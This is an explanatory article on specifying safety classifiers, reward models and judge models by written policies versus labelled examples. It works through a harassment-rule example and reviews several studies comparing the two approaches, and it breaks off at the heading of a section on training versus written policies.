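# Written rubrics versus examples for specifying classifiers and reward models

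## What does it mean to specify a category by description or by example?

Specifying a category means determining which things belong to it. A description states in words what belongs, as in a dictionary entry, a statute or a website's content policy. An example, or exemplar, is a concrete case shown with its correct label, as when a parent points at a dog and says "dog". Most specifications used in practice contain both, and anyone who wants a machine to sort or grade text has to decide how much of each to supply.

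The builders of several kinds of AI system have to convey what counts as harmful or good. A safety classifier decides whether a text or image falls into a prohibited category, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. A reward model scores another model's answers so that training can push that model towards higher scores. A judge model is a language model that grades or compares outputs, usually ones that no simple program could check. To convey what they want, builders may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a text. They may write a codebook, which gives human annotators full instructions, with definitions, boundary rules and worked examples. Or they may collect several thousand texts that people have already sorted.

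### A rule against threatening harassment

Suppose a discussion site wants to forbid threatening harassment. Its staff might write this description:

> A post breaks this rule if it names or addresses a particular person and states or implies that serious physical harm will come to them. A post that only reports or quotes someone else's threat does not break it.

Or they might show six posts with labels. The four columns on the right record features of each post.

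| | Post | Label | Names or addresses a person | Mentions violence or injury | Mentions the person's whereabouts | Quotes someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Dana, I know which bus you take and I will break your legs." | violation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | "Keep talking, Dana, and I'll knock your teeth out." | violation | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | "Lovely new front door, Dana. See you soon." | violation (ambiguous) | yes | no | yes | no |
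| 4 | "Sam wrote to Dana, 'I'll break your legs.' I have reported him." | permitted (near miss) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | "This exam is going to kill us all." | permitted (near miss) | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | "Dana, your restaurant review was lazy and wrong." | permitted | yes | no | no | no |

Posts 4 and 5 are near misses, which resemble violations but are permitted by the rule. Post 3 is an ambiguous case, which careful judges label differently even when they have the same instructions. The post is menacing if it comes from a stranger who has been quarrelling with Dana, but friendly if it comes from a neighbour. The staff had to choose a label for it, and they chose "violation".

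Real descriptions can be shorter than the invented one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers the company's free moderation service, defines "harassment/threatening" as harassment content "that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target". It defines harassment as content that expresses, incites or promotes "harassing language", so the reader must already know what harassing language is. Post 3 contains no violence, and post 4 is in doubt because the definition of threats has no exception for quotation.

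### Where the specification enters the model

A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used. Prompting steers the model through that text alone, without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training an existing model further on new data. Builders can put a description or a set of examples in either the prompt or the fine-tuning data.

The older way to specify a category for a safety classifier is to train it on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this method for the classifiers behind the company's Moderation API. Staff curate thousands of safe and unsafe texts under an existing policy, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. Training does not use the policy's wording, so the classifier must learn the policy from whatever the unsafe texts have in common, and developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

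The same announcement introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that work the other way. A developer supplies a written policy along with each text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The model is a policy-conditioned classifier, meaning that it reads the policy at the moment of use, so a new policy needs no retraining. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a family of such classifiers for monitoring AI agents, defines a policy as an ordered list of pairs, each with an identifier and a rule in ordinary language. An identifier has no meaning outside the policy supplied with it, so "R1" might stand for threats in one call and for leaked passwords in the next.

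Developers can also train a model on a written policy. In OpenAI's method, called deliberative alignment, its main reasoning models learn the text of the safety policies and then reason about them when they answer. These models talk to users, so the method produces safer answers and does not in itself build a classifier.

Prompts for judge models often include examples. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework for grading with rubrics. Its few-shot calibration option adds already graded submissions, with their correct verdicts, to the judge's prompt. The framework balances the "met" and "unmet" verdicts in these examples, since showing a judge mostly passes might bias it toward passing other work.

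| | In the prompt | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Description | gpt-oss-safeguard: a written policy accompanies every text | Deliberative alignment: OpenAI's reasoning models learn the policies themselves |
| Examples | Autorubric's few-shot calibration: graded submissions, shown beside a rubric | Moderation API classifiers: thousands of labelled texts |

Some entries in the table combine descriptions and examples. Autorubric supplements a rubric with graded submissions. OpenAI built the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks, so the model learned from examples how to apply a description. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that developers write a prompt with instructions, definitions and criteria, followed by four to six short labelled examples close to the decision boundary,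 on both sides of it.

Reward models use a special sort of example, the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which was judged better. The annotators who make these judgments may also have worked from a description. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, sort the datasets used to align language models partly by how much definition the annotators received. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions using web searches, the researchers gave their contractors a video and detailed instructions to make the comparisons as unambiguous as possible. Researchers at Anthropic who collected judgments of harmfulness deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the annotators' own views. (Kirk and colleagues call this undefined approach "descriptive", which is close to the opposite of "description" as used here.) Both procedures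 produce the same kind of record, and someone who saw only the finished pairs might not be able to tell which procedure was used.

The choice between descriptions and examples involves several questions. One is whether definitions or examples help more inside a prompt. Another is whether a model given a written policy outperforms a model trained on labels. For reward models and judges, a third is whether scoring against a rubric works better than comparing answers in pairs. These questions can have different answers. A prompt holds a handful of examples, while a training set may hold tens of thousands, so poor results from examples in prompts would be weak evidence about examples in training.

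### What a description leaves open

The words of a description need interpreting. In the harassment rule, "implies" is the obvious difficulty, and the classification of post 3 depends on how one reads that word. "Serious" is also unclear, since a threat to slap someone may or may not qualify. The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard advises policy writers to avoid "generally" and "usually" and to send ambiguous situations to a human reviewer. That is sound advice, but the harassment rule is open to dispute even though it contains neither word.

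A description can also be clear but wrong. The post "Dana, if you keep smoking it will kill you" violates the rule as written because it addresses a particular person and states that she will come to serious physical harm, but no moderator would want to remove it. The staff could add an exception for sincere warnings, but then somebody would have to judge sincerity, and people who make threats often phrase them as warnings.

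### What a set of examples leaves open

The problem with examples is that a finite set of them fits many different rules, and in a small case we can count how many. The four yes-or-no features in the table of posts allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of post. If a rule is any way of marking each kind as a violation or as permitted, there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules.

The six labelled posts are all of different kinds, so each label settles one kind and halves the number of rules that remain possible. This leaves 2^10 = 1,024 rules that fit all six posts. No example covers the other ten kinds, one of which is a post that quotes a threat together with the victim's address. For each of these ten, 512 of the remaining rules mark it as a violation and 512 permit it, so the examples alone give no guidance on how to label it.

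Prior knowledge reduces the number of candidate rules. Suppose a learner assumes only that naming a person, mentioning violence or mentioning whereabouts can never turn a violation into a permitted post, and that quoting can never turn a permitted post into a violation. Of the 1,024 rules, 14 satisfy these assumptions.

The description alone narrows the possible rules to two. Its first sentence limits violations to posts that name or address someone, which settles eight of the sixteen kinds of post. The exception for quotation settles four more. Of the remaining four kinds, two mention violence and are violations, and one mentions neither violence nor whereabouts and is permitted. The last kind, which includes post 3, mentions whereabouts but not violence, and whether it is a violation depends on how "implies" is read. The label on post 3 resolves this ambiguity and determines which of the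 two rules applies.

| What the learner has | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65,536 |
| The six examples | 1,024 |
| The six examples and the assumption about directions | 14 |
| The description | 2 |
| The description and the six examples | 1 |

This arithmetic makes the description look better than it is. It assumes that everyone agrees which features a post has, but deciding this is much of the interpretation. It also assumes that the four features are the right ones. The warning about smoking has the same four values as the threat in post 2, so no rule based on these features can permit the first and forbid the second.

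Prior knowledge can also mislead. A learner that considered only rules joining features with "and" would find none that fits all six posts. Post 2 is a violation that doesn't mention whereabouts, and post 3 is a violation that doesn't mention violence. An "and" rule covering both would have to ignore both features, so it would wrongly classify the rude remark about the restaurant review as a violation.

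More data cannot fully replace prior assumptions either. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million kinds of post, and ordinary language has far more than twenty features that matter. Every classifier trained on examples therefore relies on assumptions built into its design or acquired in earlier training. A large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about threats, so six examples in its prompt may achieve more than one would expect from the count of 1,024, though experiments are needed to measure how much more.

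When a trained classifier learns a bad rule, developers often add training examples that contradict it. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may be biased about certain demographic attributes, because such bias is common in training data. It wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, labelled hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, labelled safe. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to an earlier version of the model reduced the bias to some degree, and also raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sentence saying that insults to objects are harmless would have been easier to write, but this type of classifier can't take written instructions.

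### Sadler on standards in education

Long before language models existed, teachers faced the same problem when they had to explain what a good essay is. D. Royce Sadler, an assessment researcher at the University of Queensland, considered verbal descriptions alongside exemplars in a 1987 paper on achievement standards, and summarised the argument in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989). Teachers often recognise excellent work easily but have trouble describing what they are looking for. Sadler proposed conveying their standards to students through descriptive statements together with exemplars, and held that neither is sufficient alone.

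Sadler's reasons match the two gaps in the harassment case. Descriptions of quality depend on what he called fuzzy criteria. A fuzzy criterion, such as originality, varies continuously, whereas a sharp one, such as correct spelling, has an abrupt boundary. The word for a fuzzy criterion also has no fixed meaning outside its context. Exemplars are concrete, but one is never enough, because students need several to learn that work of equal quality can take different forms. Sadler noted that the minimum number depends on the number of criteria, because more criteria allow more ways of constructing work at a given level. He listed at least 50 published criteria for written composition, many of them overlapping. If 50 criteria were separate yes-or-no features, they would allow about a thousand trillion combinations.

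Sadler argued from theory and classroom practice rather than from a trial comparing the two methods. His learners were human students, who bring much shared background to a single well-chosen example. He seems to have had considerable influence on later practice. *スタンダード準拠評価論の成立と新たな展開*, a Japanese study of his theory, traces assessment by rubric in part to his 1987 proposal.

### Measuring whether a specification worked

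Comparisons between descriptions and examples usually rely on a few statistics. Suppose a classifier processes 100 posts, 10 of which are violations according to the reference labels.

| | Reference: violation | Reference: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Classifier passes the post | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the classifier matches the reference, 94 out of 100, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the agreement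 expected if the classifier and the reference each flagged posts at random at their own rates. In the table, chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69.

These figures can differ widely. A classifier that flagged none of the same posts would have 90% accuracy but zero recall and zero kappa. Real systems show smaller gaps. Rao and Callison-Burch had a judge model classify the length of chatbot answers, and it matched the reference label 81% of the time but identified only 14% of the answers that were too long. When they had two judge models decide whether research reports met a set of criteria, the models agreed in 78.5% of cases, but kappa was only 0.53 because two judges deciding at random would have agreed in more than half.

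A classifier's score depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of statistic. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on a public moderation dataset and an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test. The internal test gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's verdict was right under every policy. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model with 93% accuracy on each policy would score about 48%.

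For its moderation service, OpenAI reports another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. In the company's September 2024 test of the model, "harassment/threatening" scored 0.637, the lowest of 13 categories, while sexual content scored 0.950. Threats may well be harder to recognise, but this measure also tends to fall when a category is rare in the test data, so the ranking is weak evidence of how hard each category is to recognise.

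All of these statistics compare one set of labels with another, so what they establish depends on where the labels came from. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgments agree, and validity is the degree to which judgments track the quality or category they were meant to capture. Two moderators who removed every post containing the word "kill" would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but both would delete the complaint about the exam and miss the remark about Dana's front door. Sadler observed that teachers' marks can be consistent over time and between markers without being valid. He concluded that, where the purpose is to diagnose and improve work, validity should come first and reliability would follow. For a safety classifier, a high kappa between two annotators is evidence that they applied the same rule, but a high kappa between the classifier and reference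 labels is evidence of validity only if the people who wrote the labels had the right rule in mind.

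## In a prompt, do definitions or examples improve a classifier more?

Neither definitions nor examples are better in general. Four studies published in 2026 compared the two in prompts, and which worked better varied with the category, the model and the choice of examples. With capable models, a detailed description and a good set of examples often worked about equally well, but a one-line description or a careless choice of examples could do much worse.

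In all four studies only the prompt changed, and the number of examples was small, from five to about a hundred.

### Three codebooks from experimental economics

Economists who run experiments often let participants send messages, then pay annotators to sort them with a codebook. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tests which parts of three such codebooks a language model needs.

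One codebook covers promises made in the chat of a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Annotators marked what each player wrote as a promise or as empty talk.

The other two codebooks are about strategic reasoning, one in a voting game and one in a set of coordination games. Both use level-k reasoning, a theory in which a level-0 player chooses without considering how others think, a level-1 player responds to players assumed to be at level 0, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Annotators assigned the writer of each message a level, from 0 to 3 in the voting game and from 0 to 5 in the coordination games.

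Çelebi and Penczynski divided the codebooks into four parts:

- Classification instructions define the categories, typically with 6 to 15 bullet points each on what to include, edge cases and boundary rules.
- Experiment context explains the rules and payoffs of the game.
- Theory explains level-k reasoning. The promise codebook has no such part.
- Worked examples are messages with their correct labels.

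They then built prompts with different combinations of these parts. For the minimal prompt, they cut the classification instructions to one sentence and left out the other parts. In the voting game's version of that sentence, they asked for the player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2 or 3, without defining the levels. Every prompt specified the same answer format and permitted labels.

The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, along with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. It took about 703,000 calls in March and April 2026. Çelebi and Penczynski measured accuracy against the annotators' labels. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, they compared prompts message by message and counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001.

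The table gives the accuracy of GPT 5.4 without reasoning. "Description" means the instructions, context and theory together. The paper reports the gain in accuracy from adding examples to the minimal prompt, so the values for examples alone are the minimal scores plus those gains.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategic reasoning, voting game | Strategic reasoning, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
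| Minimal | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Description alone | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Examples alone | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Description and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

Examples alone scored 15.6 points higher than the description alone on promises, but 10.9 points lower in the coordination games. The difference of 3.4 points in the voting game was not significant. In all three tasks, the better of the two scored within two points of the full codebook. Çelebi and Penczynski call descriptions and examples partial substitutes, because they convey overlapping information about what the categories mean. The full codebook was never far from the best result, so including both is a sensible precaution when you don't know in advance which will work better.

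The other three models were less accurate than GPT 5.4. The paper's abstract reports 82–88% agreement with annotators for the full codebook, and later passages apply this range to all four models, but it fits only GPT 5.4, and scores across the four run from 68.2% to 88.2%. In the voting game, adding examples to the description also helped the smaller models more, raising GPT 5.4-nano from 70.2% to 78.3% and Qwen 3.5 9B from 70.8% to 82.8%, while GPT 5.4 gained less than three points.

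One important limit of the comparison is that the number of examples varied with the task, because Çelebi and Penczynski used whatever each codebook supplied. The promise codebook had 21 examples for two labels, the voting codebook had 13 for four levels, and the coordination codebook had only five. (The paper's figure of 1.25 examples per level in the coordination games implies four levels. If the scale has six, at least one level had no example.) Examples did best in the task that had the most of them and worst in the task that had the fewest. The nature of the tasks might also explain this order, and Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. An experiment that varied the number of examples within one task could separate them.

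The other limit is that Çelebi and Penczynski scored only messages on which both annotators agreed, which removes most of the ambiguous cases. They also describe their material as a best case. The players wrote under fixed rules about a narrow subject, and the codebooks were unusually thorough.

### Recognising a familiar concept and learning a new one

The description added more than 30 points to both strategic-reasoning tasks but only one to promises. Çelebi and Penczynski argue that a model can already recognise a promise because promises are common in ordinary language, but must learn from the prompt what counts as level 2. They call the promise task "recognition-heavy" and the level-k tasks "learning-heavy". When they varied only the parts of the description, the choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation in accuracy on promises, while the classification instructions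 accounted for 58% in the voting game.

This explanation fits the effect of descriptions better than the effect of examples. If GPT 5.4 had already learned what the annotators meant by a promise, 21 examples should have added little, but they added 16.6 points. More likely, the model had learned the everyday meaning of "promise" but not which borderline messages the annotators counted as promises. A message like "let's all put in ten" could be a promise or a suggestion. The annotators found such distinctions hard too. Their initial agreement on promises was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The worked examples may have shown what counted as a promise more clearly than the definitions did.

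Some results from reasoning, where the model generates intermediate text before it answers, support the same conclusion. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether reasoning could make up for a prompt with little detail. The table shows results for GPT 5.4 at high reasoning effort, with no examples in the prompt. The scores with reasoning again come from adding the reported changes to the scores without it.

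| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Minimal, with reasoning | 82.7% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| Description | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Description, with reasoning | 73.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

In the voting game, reasoning made classification worse with the minimal prompt. The levels are a convention among economists, and if the prompt doesn't specify which convention applies, the model can only elaborate on a guess. In the coordination games, reasoning recovered about 20 of the 31 points that the description would have added. Once the description was in the prompt, reasoning made no significant difference on any task. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that reasoning is at best a partial substitute for missing content.

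On promises, though, GPT 5.4 scored 9.7 points higher when it reasoned with one sentence of instructions than when it reasoned with the full description. A longer description can evidently be worse than a shorter one, even for a capable model. GPT 5.4 may have applied the written criteria more literally than the annotators had, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Presentation mattered much less than content. Once the description was in the prompt, changing headings and bullet points had almost no significant effect on any of the four models. Adding explanation that lengthened the codebook by 50–275% also made little difference to GPT 5.4's performance, and it did about as well with the raw codebook, which still contained payment instructions and software notes for the human annotators.

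### What a model takes from examples

The previous section's count of possible harassment rules assumed that a learner uses every label it receives. Earlier research on language models gave reason to doubt this. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reviews that research, including three findings relevant to comparing examples with descriptions.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that examples in a prompt can remain useful even when some of their labels are wrong. Suppose someone swapped the labels on the threat to break Dana's legs and the complaint about her restaurant review. The six posts would still show that the inputs are short messages and that each gets one of two answers, "violation" or "permitted". A model that already has some idea of what a violation is could benefit from this without learning anything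 from the labels about where the boundary lies.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on examples or replaced them with unrelated words. In the harassment case, flipping would label every threat "permitted". Larger models were better able to override the labels' usual meaning and follow the examples.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways examples can help. In task recognition, the examples identify a task the model can already do. In task learning, the model learns how inputs map to labels from the examples themselves. Çelebi and Penczynski cite this paper when they divide their own tasks into those that rely more on recognition and those that rely more on learning.

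The 2026 results suggest that examples do more than show the model the answer format. All of Çelebi and Penczynski's prompts, including the minimal one, already specified the format and the permitted labels, and examples still added between 16.6 and 37.4 points for GPT 5.4. Some of the gain could have come from showing the model what typical messages look like. Ruling that out would require repeating the experiment with shuffled labels.

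Mazzoni and Failla provide more direct evidence from a test of System One Models, which accept ordinary text but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of generated prose. One part of their benchmark uses sentences sorted under 41 policies on hate speech from Facebook. For each new sentence, they retrieved the five most similar sentences from a labelled collection and put them in the prompt with their labels. In one version they replaced the policy names with arbitrary identifiers, so only the examples showed what the labels meant. A model called Jev gave exactly the right answer for 52.5% of the sentences in that version, compared with 50.9% when the names were readable. Jev must have used the labels on the examples to do this, but it may have copied the label of a similar sentence without learning the rule behind it.

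So the older finding that wrong labels often do little harm probably applies best where the model already draws the boundary in roughly the right place. It shouldn't be read as a general rule that labels don't matter, since safety policies often require a different boundary.

### Bluesky's policy and its past decisions

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written policies with past decisions on posts from Bluesky, which are less tidy than chat messages from economics experiments. Bluesky is a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. They liken the two approaches to civil law, which emphasises codified rules, and common law, which draws on earlier rulings.

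They assembled four sets of 1,000 posts. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share the researchers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A uniform sample of all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine categories | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
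| Safe | Posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

The models were vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They included Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google's Gemma 4 was one of the best of those ten.

The instruction prompts came in four versions. The shortest contained only a one-sentence description of each label, 242 words in all. The others added Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), detailed rules on what each label covers (1,198 words), or both. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote the detailed rules themselves with help from a language model, drawing mainly on the documentation of the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

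The example prompts contained ten posts for each of the nine harmful categories, with the labels Bluesky had given them, and ten safe posts. They also kept the one-sentence label descriptions, so the comparison was between adding a long policy to short definitions and adding a hundred examples to those definitions.

The detailed rules improved results for all models on the random posts. They roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Much of this improvement probably came from the exceptions they include. The one-sentence description of "rude" covers "crude language and disrespectful comments", which, taken literally, includes much ordinary conversation. The detailed version allows crude language that expresses excitement or exasperation and doesn't attack anyone.

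The main comparison is between the complete policy and the best kind of examples. The table gives F1 for the three models that handled both well.

| Set | Model | Complete policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random | Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Random | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Moderated | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Moderated | Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
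| Moderated | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Near-moderated | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Near-moderated | Gemma 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Near-moderated | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 on the random posts, lower than all three models, whichever prompt they had. The differences between policy and examples are small. On the random posts they are also uncertain, because only about 25 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so finding or missing one changes recall by about four points. Most of the other open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the policy.

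Classifiers with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes. The reported rates imply that Gemma 4 flagged about 38 of the 1,000 random posts when given the complete policy, and about 16 of these were unsafe. With examples, it flagged 71, of which about 22 were unsafe. It therefore found about six more unsafe posts but raised about 27 more false alarms. GPT-5.6 Terra shifted in the same direction, while Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed.

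For Gemma 4, part of the shift may come from the procedure. A hundred examples with images were too many for the open-weight models to process at once, so Majumdar and colleagues divided the categories into three groups, ran each model once per group, and counted a post as unsafe if any run flagged it. This gave the open-weight models three chances to flag a safe post by mistake, compared with one when they were given the policy.

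When the two methods disagreed, the result from the policy usually matched the researchers' labels. Gemma 4 passed 27 of the moderated posts with the policy but flagged them with examples, and the researchers had judged 22 of these safe, including one consisting of the words "Performative horseshit". The reference labels may have favoured the policy, because the researchers had worked from Bluesky's written definitions, while the examples carried Bluesky's actual decisions. The researchers disagreed with about one in six of those decisions in the moderated set, so a classifier that reproduced Bluesky's decisions perfectly would have been marked wrong on those posts.

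Examples were also slower and more expensive to use. Gemma 4 processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly with examples than with the complete policy. Using examples raised the cost of running the whole benchmark from about $63 to about $2,001 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from about $41 to about $113 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Images account for much of the difference, so examples would cost less on a site where people post only text. Majumdar and colleagues prefer written policies for use at scale, and their evidence seems to support this, mostly because of cost and the weaker models' trouble with examples.

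### Six random examples against a drafted policy

Examples did much worse in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a language model could write a moderation policy by itself. Its system starts from a one-sentence definition of a category, such as harassment. It generates search queries, extracts rules from the web pages it finds, removes irrelevant and duplicate rules, and arranges the rest into sections. It repeats the search three times.

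They tested the drafted policies by giving them to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measuring F1 on a public moderation dataset from OpenAI. They compared the policies with the one-sentence definitions and with six randomly chosen examples, three unsafe and three safe.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, average F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six random examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
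| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Drafted policy | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The averages cover five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. Across the two models, the drafted policy beat the examples in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 0.20 for harassment with Qwen2.5 7B. The exception was sexual content with Llama 3.1 8B, where the examples scored 0.923 and the policy scored 0.910, although Wu and colleagues write that the policy won in every category with both models.

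The drafted policies were flawed. They included a rule that sexual messages often contain fewer first-person pronouns, which the system had derived from a newspaper report about the language of sex offenders. This rule seems unlikely to help anyone moderate a website. Policies with rules like this still beat the six examples, which shows how little the examples conveyed.

The random choice of examples explains much of this result. Harassment takes many forms, and three random cases can illustrate only a few of them. The codebook examples in the economics study, by contrast, were chosen to teach annotators the categories. In the voting game, they raised the score of even Qwen 3.5 9B by 12 points, though it is similar in size to the two models Wu and colleagues tested. Those two models were also older. So although Wu and colleagues' result is good evidence against putting a few random examples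 in a small model's prompt, it is only weak evidence about examples in general.

Descriptions vary in quality too. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check advertisements against an advertising company's policy, replacing one section of the policy at a time. For misleading financial claims, the company's own section gave an F1 of 0.833, the machine-drafted section 0.597 and a one-sentence definition 0.553. The company's rules depended on its own compliance language and particular kinds of disclaimer, which a web search couldn't supply. For exploitative advertisements, where public guidance is plentiful, the drafted section scored 0.908 and the company's 0.920.

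### Typical examples and similar examples

Majumdar and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the ten posts for each label. Random examples came from all the posts with that label. Prototypical examples were the most typical posts, those whose embeddings were closest to the label's average. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a post, so that similar posts have similar lists. Contextual examples were the posts most similar to the one under review, so they changed from post to post.

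Contextual examples did worst on Bluesky, even though they are the most relevant and Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research in which similar examples outperformed random ones. The figures below are for the random posts and combine ten models.

| Choice of examples | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Prototypical | 13.6% |
| Random | 17.2% |
| Contextual | 28.7% |

Rudeness caused the largest share of the false positives. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrongly labelled 150 safe posts as rude with prototypical examples and 291 with contextual ones. For Mistral Small 3.2, the number rose from 59 to 198. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models matched superficial features of the posts. Gemini 3.5 Flash was much less affected, with 4 to 23 false positives in each condition.

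How the researchers collected safe examples may have contributed. For a harmless post with some mild swearing, the contextual prompt included the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, which probably also contained swearing. The safe examples all came from verified organisations, which seldom swear in public. The prompt therefore contained many harmful examples that resembled the post and few safe ones that did, although OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss-safeguard recommends examples from both sides of the boundary.

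Mazzoni and Failla got better results on the same benchmark by choosing examples similar to each post under review. They replaced the images with written captions and gave Jev the five most similar posts, whether safe or unsafe. F1 rose from 73.2% without examples to 79.1%, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. With this method, Jev could see other harmless posts with swearing when reviewing a harmless post with swearing. The examples also carried the researchers' labels, the same kind Jev had to predict.

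The way the benchmark was built may have made the task easier. A quarter of the original posts came from verified organisations, and all of these were safe. A post from a university will often resemble posts from other universities, so its nearest neighbours may reveal the answer before the model considers the content. The gain might be smaller on an ordinary stream of posts.

### Adding rules to precedents, and precedents to rules

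Mazzoni and Failla also measured what examples add to a written policy and what a written policy adds to examples, a comparison that most studies omit. The examples were again the five most similar past cases, which they call precedents.

Besides the Facebook policies, they used comments from Reddit, where each community has its own rules. The comments come in pairs from the same discussion, one that breaks a named rule and one that complies. To be correct, a model must name the rule a comment breaks, or answer that it breaks none.

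The results for policy and precedents are hard to compare directly because the model had different numbers of answers to choose from. It chose from all the rules when given the written policy, but with precedents alone it chose only from the rules that appeared among the five precedents, plus "no rules broken". A correct guess is more likely with the shorter list, so Mazzoni and Failla also tested policy and precedents together, once with each list. The table shows Jev's accuracy.

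| Possible answers | Prompt | Reddit, six large communities | Reddit, all communities | Facebook hate-speech policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | Written rules | 52.7% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| All rules | Written rules and precedents | 65.1% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Short list | Precedents | 72.5% | 58.3% | 50.9% |
| Short list | Precedents and written rules | 71.1% | 58.2% | 50.8% |

With the full list of answers, adding precedents to the written rules raised accuracy by 5 to 22 points. With the short list, adding the written rules to the precedents made almost no difference, and slightly lowered accuracy in the large Reddit communities. The precedents therefore gave Jev nearly all the useful information in the rules, plus much that the rules lacked. But the precedents in these tests included readable rule names, and a name like "no personal attacks" is already a short description.

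The accuracy figures obscure a weakness of using precedents alone, because a model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50% on Reddit. Across all communities, Jev with precedents alone named the right rule for only 26.5% of the comments that broke one, compared with 35.3% for the written rules alone and 43.9% for the full list with both. If none of the five precedents broke the relevant rule, that rule was missing from the list and Jev could not choose it. Rare violations are likely to be missed most often because a site has few past cases of them, whereas a written rule can cover a violation that has never happened before.

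The benefit also depended on the model. Laya, the other System One Model in the benchmark, gained little from precedents on Reddit. Adding precedents to the written rules lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points in the large communities.

Retrieval makes the distinction between a prompt and a training set less clear. Each prompt to Jev contained only five Facebook examples, but the system selected them from more than 3,000 labelled sentences. A site with that many labels could also train a classifier on them.

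## When does training on labelled examples beat reading a written policy?

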